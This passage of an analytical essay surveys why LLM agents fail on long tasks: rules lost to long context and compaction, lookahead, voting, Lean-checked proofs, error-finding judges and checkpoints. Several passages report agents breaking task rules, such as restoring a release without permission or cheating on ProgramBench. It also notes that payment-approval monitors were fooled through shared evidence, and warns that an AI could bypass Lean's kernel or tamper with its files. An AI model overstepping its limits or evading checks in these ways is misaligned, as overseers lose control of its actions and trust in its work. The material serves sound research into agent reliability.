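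*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) attributes the loss to a gap between what users mean and what the model understands, and argues that larger models alone won't close it. Training can close it, at least in small models. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to handle a request split across messages as they would handle the complete one. The models then reached 92–100% of their single-message performance, so a fixed limit of the architecture is an unlikely explanation.

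All these tests end with a question or request that gives the model some idea of what to look for, but there is usually no such cue for a standing rule. For example, an agent might read a ban on bullet points, and 20 turns later the user might ask for a report without mentioning the ban.

### Rules to act and rules to refrain

*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tests whether agents keep following rules of this kind. The agent investigates a simulated server fault, and in turn 2 it reads a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three are commission rules, which tell the agent to do something: begin every reply with "STATUS:", include an incident number, and end with an audit tag. The other five are omission rules, which forbid bullet points, headers, code blocks, the first person and the word "however". At turn 5, 10,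 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asks for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checks the report against every rule.

Gamage's study covers 12 models and 4,416 trials but includes results for individual rules from only four models. The table shows the percentage of reports that followed each rule, and each percentage is based on about 30 trials.

| Model and rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
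|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3, include incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3, no bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| Mistral Large 3, no code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| Mistral Large 3, no "however" | 100 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 93 | 100 |
| Qwen 3.5, no bullet points | 60 | 37 | 30 | 27 | 20 | 10 |
| Qwen 3.5, end with audit tag | 47 | 23 | 40 | 40 | 43 | 33 |
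| Gemma 4, no bullet points | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gamage's main result, a fall in compliance from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16, comes from one prohibition in one model, Mistral. Most of Mistral's other prohibitions held up well. Qwen followed the audit-tag rule less than half the time at every depth, although that rule is a requirement rather than a prohibition, and Gemma broke almost no rules. The type of rule therefore can't be the only thing that matters. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in nearly every trial, even at turn 5, so length explains little of their failure.

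Prohibitions are also easier to break in a long reply, because a single bullet point anywhere counts as a violation. A requirement to include the incident number takes only one mention to meet. Gamage didn't adjust for the length of the reports, so if later reports were longer, part of the decline may come from the extra chances to break a prohibition.

Gamage favors diluted attention as the explanation. As the conversation grows, the policy file gets a smaller share of the model's attention, until the rule against bullet points can no longer override the model's tendency to use them. The alternative is that the model's own replies reinforce some rules. Each reply with the incident number gives the model an example to copy, but a reply without bullet points leaves no visible pattern. Once a bullet point appears, it becomes an example too, much like the wrong totals that led models to make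 new mistakes in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum test.

Reinforcement needs time to work, so compliance with the requirements could start low and then rise. Gamage argues instead that reinforcement would have made compliance high from the start, which it wasn't in every model. But the fourth model, Nemotron, included the incident number in 37% of reports at turn 5 and 100% at turn 25, as one would expect if it were learning from its own replies.

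Another comparison counts against the simplest version of dilution, in which length alone dilutes attention. Gamage added about 10,000 tokens of descriptions of cloud-computing tools to the context, which made Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B break rules more often. Neutral descriptions of similar length had 38% of that effect on Gemini and none on Llama. The content of the added text seems to matter more than its length, as it did with the math problems.

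Neither model is among the four with results for individual rules, and Gamage couldn't measure attention in any of those four. To separate the explanations, an experimenter could edit the earlier replies so that they follow every rule and then ask for the report. If bullet points still appeared more often at turn 25 than at turn 5, the model's own mistakes couldn't explain the increase. Gamage recommends restating prohibitions every few turns, but didn't test this.

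### How compaction removes a rule

Compaction can remove a rule from the context altogether. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) studied compaction in OpenCode, an open-source harness.

1. After each of the model's turns, the harness compares the number of tokens in use with a threshold.
2. At the threshold, it asks the model to summarize what it has done, what comes next, which files it is changing and which constraints should persist.
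3. It starts a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. The old history is gone, but files the agent has written are still on disk.

In Wang and colleagues' tests, summarizing shrank 100,000-token histories by a factor of 182 on average. Longer histories didn't get much longer summaries. With one prompt, gpt-oss-120b summarized 10,000 tokens of agent history in 533 tokens and 100,000 in 631. Summaries of long histories therefore leave out a larger share of the text, so a one-sentence rule is more likely to be lost. For these agent histories, up to about 90% of rules survived at 10,000 tokens, but no open-weight model preserved more than 36% of them at 100,000.

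Salle and colleagues used ProgramBench, in which an agent has to rebuild a program without seeing its source code. The first message forbids using the internet, copying the original program and submitting work derived from it. Nothing repeats these rules later, so after a compaction the agent has them only if the summary includes them.

| Model | Rules missing from the average summary (of 3) | Summaries missing at least one | Summaries missing all three |
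|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.51 | 43% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.76 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 2.73 | 99% | 80% |

On average, the first summary was missing 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth was missing 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. These figures include rules already missing from earlier summaries, so they aren't rates of new loss. The loss compounds because the model writes each summary from a context that begins with the previous one, so it can't recover a rule once a summary has left it out.

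The loss of rules compounds more slowly than a constant rate would predict. The first summary kept about 69% of the rules. If each later summary had kept 69% of the rules still left, the tenth would have been missing about 2.9 rules. Rules that survive one summary are evidently more likely to survive the next, at least in some runs. The mix of models may also explain part of the rise in missing rules, because the GPT models lost more rules and compacted more often, so they probably produced most of the later summaries.

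These losses barely show in the agents' test scores. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction began at 160,000 tokens or 380,000, even though the lower threshold meant several times as many compactions. Salle and colleagues explain that an agent can recover its progress by rereading its own files, but the rules are written only in the context that gets compacted.

A sample of 44 of real users' coding sessions with an agent contained 269 constraints that the users had stated before a compaction. The next summary dropped 19% of them. It dropped 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. With a second model as judge, the overall loss was 24.5% and the broad pattern was the same.

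This resembles Gamage's contrast between requirements and prohibitions, but it divides the rules differently. "Work through the files one at a time" is a requirement, yet summaries drop instructions like it about as often as they drop prohibitions. A model that summarizes its work probably includes the information required to continue, and it can continue without the user's instructions on how to do the work.

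The share of rules that summaries preserve varies widely. Wang and colleagues' summaries preserved 17% on average, compared with 81% in the user sessions. They inserted most of their rules into unrelated histories and mainly used smaller models. But even with 126 constraints from real software projects, no method preserved more than 29%. With the same summarizing prompt, GPT-5.4-mini preserved 98% of rules in research histories and 7% in long chats.

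### Does losing a rule make an agent break it?

In most of the GPT models' violating runs on ProgramBench, the first violation came after a summary that had dropped the rule in question. The first violation came before any compaction in only 1 of 11 violating runs for GPT-5.4 and none of 10 for GPT-5.3-Codex, compared with 10 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.6. Salle and colleagues write that lost rules can't have started the cheating because it began before the first compaction, but their breakdown supports this only for Claude Opus 4.6.

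That timing is weak evidence, because the GPT models' summaries lacked most rules most of the time anyway. A fairer comparison covers the periods between one compaction and the next, in runs with no earlier violation. Agents broke a rule in 23 of 3,940 cases (0.6%) when the latest summary had dropped it, and in 3 of 1,040 (0.3%) when the summary still contained it. A difference this small could easily be due to chance.

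In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect when they controlled what the summary contained. In one simulated task, the agent had to investigate a failed software release and plan a return to the previous version. It was not allowed to carry out the plan, and it had to wait for the release owner if a trial run failed. The trial run failed, and the agent immediately gained access to a tool that could restore the previous version.

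One version of the summary included the goal and the fact that direct restoration was possible, but left out the ban. The model hy4-preview then restored the old version without permission. When the summary included the ban, the same model asked the release owner what to do.

Across this and three similar tasks, with five models and 100 runs for each version, agents broke the rules in 87% of runs when the summary omitted them, and in none when agents had the full history or a summary that included the rules. These four tasks had the highest violation rates out of ten. Across all ten, agents broke the rules in 62% of runs when the rules were omitted and in none of the 250 runs when they were restored.

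Restoring the old version was reasonable given the agent's context, and an engineer who had read only the incomplete summary might well have done the same. Similarly, another agent wrote competent web pages but put them in the wrong folder. The researchers wrote the incomplete summaries themselves, so the results show how much harm a missing rule can do, but not how often real summaries omit one.

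The two studies are easier to reconcile if a missing rule matters only when the agent has an occasion to break it. In another of Ying and colleagues' experiments, agents without the rules never broke them when no forbidden action was available, but did so in 55% of runs when one was. An agent on ProgramBench may go through many compactions without a particular reason to use the internet.

Agents sometimes break a rule even when it is present and recent. In runs of about 1,400 steps, Claude Opus 4.6 typically first broke a rule within about 30 steps, before any compaction. In Ying and colleagues' experiment with six other tasks, agents that had the full instructions and could take a forbidden action did so in 9.3% of runs. Removal and distance don't explain these cases well. The agents may have set the rule aside to finish the task or read it more loosely than its author intended. Restating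 the rule in the same words might not help in either case.

### Which cause resembles multiplication?

A rule that is still in the input but has too little influence on the model is the closest parallel to the long-range dependencies in multiplication. In both cases, the network has to use information from its input at the right moment, as the successful multiplication network did when it attended to the necessary digits. But those digits were only a few positions away, and the difficulty was learning which of them to combine. A model that overlooks a rule can usually follow it when someone points it out, and repeating the rule at the end of the input often restores its influence.

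When compaction removes a constraint, the problem is different, because attention can't recover text that is no longer in the input. Multiplication tests can't measure this, because the model has every digit in its input. The closest parallel in arithmetic is a wrong carry, which affects later digits much as an omission from one summary passes to the next. Multiplication has no parallel to an agent deliberately setting aside a rule, because a model gains nothing by ignoring a digit.

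## What keeps an early error from spreading?

Designers can try to stop an early error before an agent acts, just after it acts, or once the error has done damage. In the Alex Turner run, the agent could have thought through the consequences of renaming its account. A check after the message went out could have shown that it had gone to the wrong person. Later, somebody could have changed the name back and written to the real Alex. These remedies are more general than reasoning before each answer, which reduces self-conditioning, or restating a rule after compaction.

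### Looking ahead before acting

An agent that always takes the best-looking next action can commit early to a route that doesn't reach the goal. With lookahead, the agent instead simulates what would follow each possible action and chooses among them based on the results.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested lookahead in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, using questions that a model answers by following links in a database of facts. For example, to find the currency of the country where a novel's author was born, the model should go from the novel to its author, then to the author's country of birth, and then to that country's currency. The novel's "country" link may look like a better start because the question mentions a country. The researchers use the term "myopic trap" for an action like this, which scores well immediately but leads to a bad outcome.

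In one study, Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, was given a set of facts that always contained a route to the answer, and three ways of choosing each link in the route were compared. The first took the best-looking link at each step. The second, beam search, kept several partial routes open but still ranked them by how good each step had looked. The third, lookahead, simulated further steps before each choice. With the first two methods, the model usually left the correct route within the first few decisions and rarely recovered. With lookahead, it made its first error later and recovered more often, regardless of where that error occurred.

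All three methods did equally well when the researchers forced the model to start with the correct link, and all three failed when they forced it to start with a trap. Much of lookahead's advantage therefore came from choosing a better first link. The model also recovered better from other errors with lookahead, which may be partly because those errors were milder.

Wang and colleagues also prove that however many routes beam search keeps, there is some problem in which it discards the best one at the first step. Looking one step ahead solves some problems that no method based only on the current step's score can solve. But a short lookahead still can't detect a penalty that appears ten steps later.

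The full method, FLARE, simulates many sequences of actions and uses the results to score the first action in each. It takes only the best first action, then plans again. Llama 3.1 8B with FLARE often did better than GPT-4o reasoning step by step.

FLARE requires knowing what every action will do and how good each outcome is. That information is available for a fixed database but not for a company's chat system. The agent in the Alex Turner run would have had to guess what renaming its account would do, and if it wrongly expected the new name to help, lookahead would have led to the same mistake. The paper's broader claim that reasoning isn't planning also depends on defining reasoning as choosing the best-looking next step. But a model can write out the likely consequences of an action before taking it, which is a form of lookahead.

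### Voting on small steps

Another approach is to do each step several times and compare the answers. Suppose that three copies of a model answer separately, each is wrong 1% of the time, and the majority decides. In the worst case, where wrong answers always agree, the majority is wrong whenever at least two copies are:

- Chance of a wrong majority = 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%

The number of steps an agent can take with even odds of making no mistake rises from 69 to about 2,300 (0.693 ÷ 0.000298). That is about 33 times as many steps for three times the computation, but the gain depends on the copies making their mistakes independently.

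Suppose instead that every copy makes the same error on one step in a thousand, while the other errors are independent and each copy is still wrong 1% of the time overall. Voting can't fix the shared errors, so the even-odds length is only about 560 steps. Even with unlimited votes, it can't exceed 693. If the copies always make the same mistakes, voting doesn't help and the length stays at 69.

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* uses a stricter rule for its 20-disk Tower of Hanoi. The software keeps asking for answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If each vote is right with probability p, and there is only one wrong answer to compete with, the formula is:

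- Chance that the right answer wins = 1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − p) ÷ p)ᵏ)

With an error rate of 0.1% per vote, requiring a lead of two votes gives about a 35% chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right. Requiring a lead of three raises it to 99.9%. The lead needed for a given chance of success grows logarithmically with the number of steps, so even much longer tasks need few extra votes per step.

The researchers used a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, and accepted an answer once it led by three votes. Each call received the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and returned the next move and the resulting position. The next call started from the winning answer, without the long history that makes errors more likely in a single run. The system got every move right.

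The steps had to be small because two votes count as the same only if they match exactly. If each call had to make 1,000 moves with a 1% chance of error on each, only about one answer in 23,000 would be entirely correct. The software would have to collect a huge number of answers before two correct ones matched.

In a trial on 10,000 sampled steps, two separate runs never failed on the same step. But in the full run, the first two votes were both wrong more often than if errors had been independent, and one step took 18 rounds of voting. To reduce these shared errors, the software discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers beyond about 700 tokens were wrong roughly one time in ten, compared with about one in a thousand for shorter ones. Long or badly formatted answers were apparently a sign that the model had become confused.

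The puzzle suits voting unusually well. The researchers supplied the strategy and the division into steps, and the current position contains everything the next move depends on. Voting also requires the right answer to be the model's most likely one, because if a wrong answer is most likely, more votes make it more certain to win. In real tasks, the most likely answer may often be wrong. Nguyen and Fithian found that a model's repeated attempts at a task usually all succeed or all fail, so the attempts probably share many of their errors.

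Checkers can miss the same mistakes too. If two checkers each miss 10% of mistakes independently, only 1% of mistakes get past both. But if the second misses 80% of what the first misses, 8% get past both. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang et al.) cites a study of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors exploited a source of evidence they shared. Counting independent sources instead of monitors' votes blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best voting rule at the same level of safety blocked 7.4%.

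### Checking every link with a program

Voting only compares a model's answers with each other. In mathematics, a program can instead check each step against the rules of logic. Lean is a language for writing mathematics in enough detail for these checks, and its kernel, a small core program, performs them.

Axiom Math's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company produced a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups. The theorem lists all the building blocks of finite groups, which describe symmetry. Its original proof fills about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Dozens of AI agents, directed by Axiom's engineers and mathematicians, completed the Lean version in 24 days. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, reports that this version has 43.1 million lines and that Lean's kernel checked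 every logical step.

With a check like this, mistakes still take time, but no later proof relies on a faulty one. Suppose an agent proves a statement correctly in 30% of its attempts. Without a check, its chance of getting 100 statements right in a row is practically zero. With one, it can retry each statement until the kernel accepts the proof, which takes 3.3 attempts on average, or about 333 for all 100. The expected total grows in proportion to the number of statements.

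Axiom's line count doesn't show how long the dependency chains are, because many of the theorems don't depend on each other. A smaller project gives some idea of their length. The journalist 韩 (2026), in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程*, describes FormaTheoria, a system that has produced a Lean-style checked proof of the Bender–Suzuki theorem, a step towards the classification. The proof contains 30,298 statements, and its longest dependency chain has 458 levels. If each statement had a 99.9% chance of being right and nobody checked them, the chance that all were right would be less than one in ten trillion.

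The agents also need to know what others have already proved. Anthropic reports that dozens of Claude agents produced a checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. They proved 30,300 theorems, 29,500 of which were used in the final proof. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University lab whose members helped build the platform, describes a shared tree of statements linked by their proofs. The tree records the work outside any one agent's context, so compaction can't remove it.

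Axiom gave its agents an initial blueprint of the proof, so they didn't have to plan the whole project. But the blueprint followed human literature that contained errors. Axiom counts 34 noteworthy places where the work had to depart from the published record. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, where the project found a problem in a published argument and took a different route. The check therefore caught errors in the plan as well as in its execution.

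Lean's kernel can't check whether a statement means what its author intended. Testa (2026), in *Maintaining a Large Formalization Project 2*, warns that AI-written definitions and statements are more likely than human ones to miss the intended meaning. If a definition of "simple group" mistakenly left out some simple groups, agents could then prove a correct theorem about the wrong objects. Some such errors would be discovered when a later proof turned out to be impossible, but others might not. Testa also warns that an AI might use Lean's flexibility to bypass the kernel or tamper with the files it produces.

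Most tasks have no equivalent of the kernel. Software has tests, but they detect only the faults that somebody thought to test for. No program can decide whether a research report is sound or whether an agent asked the right colleague.

### Finding the mistake without a formal check

When no such program exists, another language model can read the trajectory and look for the mistake. Rahman and colleagues tested six leading models on TRAVERSE, a benchmark of 1,423 runs in which people had marked the first mistake. The best model found the exact step in 26.8% of flawed software runs and 32.3% of flawed computer-use runs. The best result on science runs was 63.2%, but those runs were much shorter.

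The table shows results for four of the models on software runs. The last column comes from the published scores and the number of runs.

| Judge | Exact first mistake | Within three steps | Flawed runs flagged | Clean runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27% | 46% | 71% | 48% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22% | 49% | 82% | 55% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12% | 31% | 62% | 34% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7% | 17% | 32% | 17% |

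As a judge, GPT-5.5 caught most of the flawed runs but also flagged more than half of the clean ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged far fewer clean runs but missed about two thirds of the flawed ones. An agent that stopped or went back whenever its judge flagged an error would waste a lot of good work with GPT-5.5, while with Claude Opus 4.6 it would usually continue a flawed run.

Rahman and colleagues conclude that models detect flawed runs much more reliably in computer use. The best judge there had an F1 score of 88%, which combines the share of flawed runs flagged with the share of flags that are right. But three quarters of the computer-use runs in TRAVERSE are flawed, so a judge that flagged every run would score 86%. GPT-5.5 nearly did this, flagging 98% of the flawed runs and about 80% of the clean ones.

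Training helps a verifier locate the first mistake in a run. The researchers trained Scout, a model with 4 billion parameters, on 1,904 runs with every step labeled. Because most steps in a run are correct, a verifier can score well by approving everything. It would recognize 100% of the correct steps and 0% of the wrong ones, for an average of 50%. Scout's reward on flawed runs therefore depended mainly on the product of the two percentages, which would be zero for such a verifier. On held-out software and computer-use runs, Scout located first mistakes more accurately than the much larger models. The researchers report that it could also locate mistakes in science runs, although its training included none.

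Scout can also choose the best of several attempts at a task. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, its choices succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6. When Gemini 3.1 Pro made the choice instead, the success rate was 84.3%. On SWE-bench Verified, Scout raised success only from 75.6% to 78.0%, and a single attempt by Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 76.8%.

The Terminal-Bench gain is seven or eight of 89 tasks. Most of Scout's training runs also came from Terminal-Bench, and Rahman and colleagues offer this as a reason for the larger gain there. Some of those runs may have been attempts at the same tasks, which would have given Scout an advantage it wouldn't have on new work.

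Choosing between finished attempts also doesn't stop an error from spreading within any of them. It works only if at least one attempt succeeds and failed attempts do no lasting harm. Rahman and colleagues suggest using a verifier during a run, so that the agent can back out before an error spreads, but they didn't test this. A warning might not be enough, since agents in their data recovered about as often whether or not they had noticed their first mistake.

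### Which checks would have reached the error?

Wang and colleagues studied 95 failed multi-agent runs. They also asked which kinds of control could have both detected the error in each run and acted on it. The next table gives their results for five controls. The examples apply each control to the Alex Turner run, which wasn't among the 95.

| Control | Example | Runs it would have reached |
|---|---|---|
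| Separate judge that reads unused evidence | Notice that the message to "Alex" is in Mike Chen's chat | 74% |
| Task limits fixed at the start | Forbid changes to the staff directory | 67% |
| Checking beliefs against the environment | Confirm that Alex has the message before waiting | 43% |
| Rule for ending stalled runs | Stop after several identical waits | 40% |
| Source required for every stored fact | Reject a guessed repository address | 38% |

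Requiring a source was the most direct control in 20 runs, more than any other control. Most of these runs went wrong because an agent had made something up.

The percentages are Claude's judgments from the records, and nobody reran the agents with the controls in place. Reaching 74% would require a judge that detects what the agents overlooked, but the best judges on TRAVERSE found the first mistake in fewer than a third of long runs. These figures are better read as upper limits on what each control could achieve.

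### Restoring an earlier state

If an error gets past these checks, the only option left is to repair it. Wang and colleagues use a simple model to show how much repair can help. At each step, a run without an error has a 3% chance of picking one up, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without repair, about 11% of runs survive 100 steps. If an existing error also has a 25% chance of being repaired at each step, about 64% survive. Halving the rate of new errors instead would raise survival only to about 31%. The values are invented, but the model shows why quick repair can help more than a large improvement in accuracy.

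One way to repair a run is to save copies of the agent's state, called checkpoints, and return to one from before the error. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, so the restored agent would have followed the same faulty instructions. In the remaining four, the error had reached state that several agents shared.

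A restart works well after a random slip, because an agent that misreads one invoice in a hundred will probably read the same invoice correctly the second time. Restarting does little when the agent's instructions led to the error. In ten of the runs, a manager agent gave its team a garbled version of the task or a different task, so restoring the team's state would bring back the same wrong task.

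The restored agent therefore needs to know what went wrong. AgentRewind, one of several recovery systems that Wang and colleagues review, gives the agent information from its previous attempt when it resumes. This fits Pakhomov and colleagues' finding that a note about a mistake helped more than a cleaned-up history. Something also has to detect the error before anyone can decide to restore. Checkpoints were among the controls that would have both detected and reached the error in only one of the 95 runs, presumably because a saved copy can't reveal that anything is wrong.

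Restoring an agent to an earlier point doesn't undo the changes it has made elsewhere. Restoring the agent in the Alex Turner run to just before its message would still have left two people called Alex Turner in the directory. Restoring it to before the rename, without resetting the directory, would also have left it with no record that its own rename had produced one of them.

An agent that returns to a checkpoint may also repeat an action that has already taken effect. Suppose it pays a supplier, loses the confirmation, and returns to a checkpoint from before the payment. Ordinary software avoids paying twice by attaching a unique key to each request, so that the bank can ignore a second request with the same key. But an agent writes the request again and may produce a different key or slightly different details, which the bank would treat as a new payment. In one benchmark that Wang and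 colleagues cite, retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the outside effect in 53% of trials. In another, attaching a key to every write cut duplicates from 28% to 4%.

Some systems keep a log of outside actions and return the recorded result when a restored agent tries to repeat one. Others hold messages and payments in a queue until they pass a check, which avoids having to undo them but causes delays. Once an action takes effect, the agent can sometimes offset it, for example by requesting a refund, but that can fail. In 92 of the 95 runs, no action touched a shared or outside system. So for agents that send messages and spend money, restoring their own state would probably be enough in fewer than 35 of 95 runs.

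## Does difficulty with arithmetic predict how agents fail?

The word "predict" could mean three things. Trouble with arithmetic and trouble with long agent tasks could have the same cause inside the transformer. Success rates could fall with task length in the same way on both, so that a curve measured on quick calculations would also apply to long agent runs. Or models that are better at arithmetic could also be better agents, whatever the reason. Any of these could be true without the others. If larger models were better at everything, for example, arithmetic scores would rank agents correctly even if the two kinds of failure had nothing else in common.

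### The same cause?

Bai and colleagues trained a small network that failed because it never learned to compute running sums inside its layers during ordinary training. An agent rarely has to work that way, since it can write down partial results and use tools. Difficulty calculating without written steps therefore doesn't explain why an agent that writes thousands of steps still fails.

Agents have evidently improved a great deal, while models' ability to calculate without written reasoning has not kept pace. This also suggests that unwritten calculation isn't what held agents back. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from the AI safety organization Redwood Research, reports that the time horizon of models that write no chain of thought (CoT) has doubled only about half as fast as METR's horizon for agents. The two trends separated after GPT-4 because,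 according to Redwood, most of the gains since then came from written reasoning. The comparison is rough, since the questions and the agent tasks differ in content.

Some of the weakness in arithmetic carries over to agent tasks. An agent produces each token with a fixed number of layers, so if it issues a command without reasoning first, it has to work out the details without writing down any intermediate steps. It also has to keep intermediate results and retrieve the right one later, as the successful multiplication network did with its digit products.

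Unlike a digit product, however, a file's location or a customer's order can change. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) treats finding a fact and knowing whether it still holds as separate abilities, and tests the latter in 234 scenarios that run over several sessions. Every memory system tested improved with a small add-on that gave the model an explicit record of the current state. A comparison with extra text of the same length and cost showed that part of the gain came from the record's structure. The remedy in multiplication was similar, since the network succeeded when it was trained to predict the running sum. But a clear record of the current state would help almost anyone with a long task, so the similarity is weak evidence that the two failures have the same cause.

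### The same decline with length?

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) is the most direct attempt to connect exact calculation with agent work. Its main test gives a model a list of 8, 12 or 16 numbers and a target order. The model may only swap adjacent numbers, and must write out each swap and the resulting list. To turn 1 2 3 into 3 1 2, it could swap the last two numbers to get 1 3 2, then the first two to get 3 1 2. The depth of a problem is the smallest number of swaps that solves it, which is two here. A program applies the model's swaps to the starting list and checks the final order.

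Guo and colleagues propose that mistakes become more likely as the chain gets longer:

- Error rate at step d = base rate + growth per step × d

For GPT-4o, the fitted base rate is 2% and the growth is 0.1 percentage points per step, so the error rate is 3% at step 10 and 5% at step 30. Adding up these rates gives an approximate upper limit on the chance of making no mistakes:

- Chance of no mistakes in d steps = e to the power −(0.02 × d + 0.0005 × d²)

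At a depth of 30, the formula gives a success rate of 35%, and GPT-4o solved 34% of the problems. A constant error rate of 2% would have given about 55%. The researchers fitted the formula to these same results, so the close match isn't an independent test. The formula's success rate falls to 50% at a depth of 22, which they call GPT-4o's deterministic horizon. It stays at 95% or higher only up to a depth of two or three.

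The next table shows GPT-4o's results when it reasoned in writing and when it could call a program that finds the shortest solution.

| Depth | Written reasoning | With the solver |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 | 88% | 94% |
| 11–20 | 65% | 94% |
| 21–30 | 43% | 92% |
| 31–40 | 26% | 89% |
| 41–50 | 14% | 87% |
| Over 50 | 7% | 82% |

Across twelve models, the 50% horizon ranged from 19 swaps for Qwen-2.5-7B to 31 for o3-mini. On problems deeper than 20, the models solved 17–42% with written reasoning and 76–94% with the solver. Most of the failures that remained with the solver were formatting and copying errors the model made when passing the problem to it or passing the answer back.

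Guo and colleagues then tested four of the models on 500 realistic tasks from each of three sources: software bugs from SWE-Bench, website tasks from WebArena, and SQL database queries. The 50% horizons were 19–28 steps for the bugs, 19–26 for the websites and 21–30 for the queries. GPT-4o had a horizon of 24 steps on a test of chained arithmetic, compared with 19 for the bugs, 19 for the websites and 21 for the queries. Taken at face value, this means an arithmetic test that is easy to run gives a good estimate of how far a model gets in practical work.

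The researchers chose tasks that need exact tracking. For example, each bug had to involve at least three variables and two files, and each query had to combine at least three tables. Similar horizons on these tasks are weak evidence about ordinary agent work, where an approximate answer may do and the agent can check its progress.

It is also unclear what counts as a step. GPT-4o's 50% horizon on the database queries was 21 steps, and it got only 31% of them right, so most of the queries should have been longer than 21 steps. But the average query combined 4.2 tables using 7.8 conditions. Either the 31% score covers only the deepest queries, or a step is much smaller than one condition.

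The horizons for the swapping task don't always match the scores either. Llama-3.3-70B has a horizon of 28 but solved only 25% of the problems deeper than 20. The formula predicts at least 37% for that horizon, with the minimum at a base error rate of zero.

### Is attention to blame?

Guo and colleagues attribute the rising error rate to attention, which they think spreads more thinly as a model's reasoning gets longer. They measured attention entropy, which is higher when attention spreads over more positions, in five open models. Entropy rose with each step, and higher entropy went with lower accuracy (correlations of about −0.7). But because entropy rises and accuracy falls as the number of steps grows, the two would correlate even if neither affected the other.

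The researchers calculate that the measured rise in entropy accounts for only about 11% of the growth in the error rate. They attribute the rest to weaker attention on the tokens that record the current state, but they didn't measure that attention. Their formula also uses two parameters for the growth per step, an attention decay rate of 0.15 and an effective length of 150 steps. The data determine only the ratio of the two, so the separate values are assumptions.

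One argument that the limit lies in the architecture is that training didn't remove it. After Llama-3.1-8B trained on 5,000 correct solutions, its accuracy on problems deeper than 20 rose by only 0.9 percentage points. But ordinary training also failed on multiplication, and a different training method then succeeded with the same network. One training run on one small model therefore can't show that every method would fail.

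In another experiment, they cut Llama-3.3-70B's context window from 128,000 tokens to 8,000, which barely changed the model's horizon. They conclude that window size isn't what limits the model. That may be true, but its solutions averaged only about 1,400 tokens, so nearly all would still have fitted in the smaller window.

### Why some models last for thousands of steps

A horizon of 19 to 31 steps seems to conflict with Sinha and colleagues' finding that GPT-5 kept a running sum for more than 2,000 steps in a single answer. Guo and colleagues didn't test GPT-5, and some of their models were older, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. They ran o3 and o3-mini at medium reasoning effort, and capped visible answers at 8,192 tokens, which may have cut off a few of the longest attempts.

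Both studies tested DeepSeek-R1, so the age of the models can't be the whole explanation. The model could add up more than 100 words at an 80% success rate, but managed only 29 swaps even at a 50% success rate.

A running sum is a single number, and a model that loses track of it can add the values again in any order. In the swapping task, the model has to decide which swaps to make and copy as many as 16 numbers at every step, and the order of the swaps matters. A horizon measured in steps on one kind of task can therefore be wrong by a large factor for another.

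The decline also differs in shape. The error rate that Guo and colleagues report rises with each step, whereas the hazard rate that Ord reports for agents on METR's tasks falls with task length. The next table compares these two curves and a constant-hazard curve at half and double each curve's 50% horizon.

| Length of task | GPT-4o on swaps (fitted formula) | Constant hazard | Typical agent on METR's tasks |
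|---|---|---|---|
| Half the horizon | 75% | 71% | 63% |
| Double the horizon | 15% | 25% | 35% |

The curve measured on number swaps would overestimate agents' success on short tasks and underestimate it on long ones. Much of the difference may come from METR's mix of easy and hard tasks, since the swapping problems differ in little except depth and list length. The risk of failure could still rise during a single agent run.

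*LongDS-Bench* (2026) provides some evidence that difficulty with arithmetic predicts how agents fail. Its agents analyzed data over many turns, and their accuracy was nearly 47 percentage points lower in the last tenth of a task than in the first. Accuracy also fell when a request depended on a larger number of earlier results or on older ones. In a different set of agent tests, *AgentLongBench* (2026) finds that context length alone doesn't explain the failures, and that models struggle to update an exact state over many steps. These results resemble those from the swapping task more than METR's curve does. But late turns in *LongDS-Bench* may inherit wrong results from earlier ones. They may also be harder, because agents did worse on requests to revise or restore an earlier analysis, which can't come first.

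### Do the same models do well at both?

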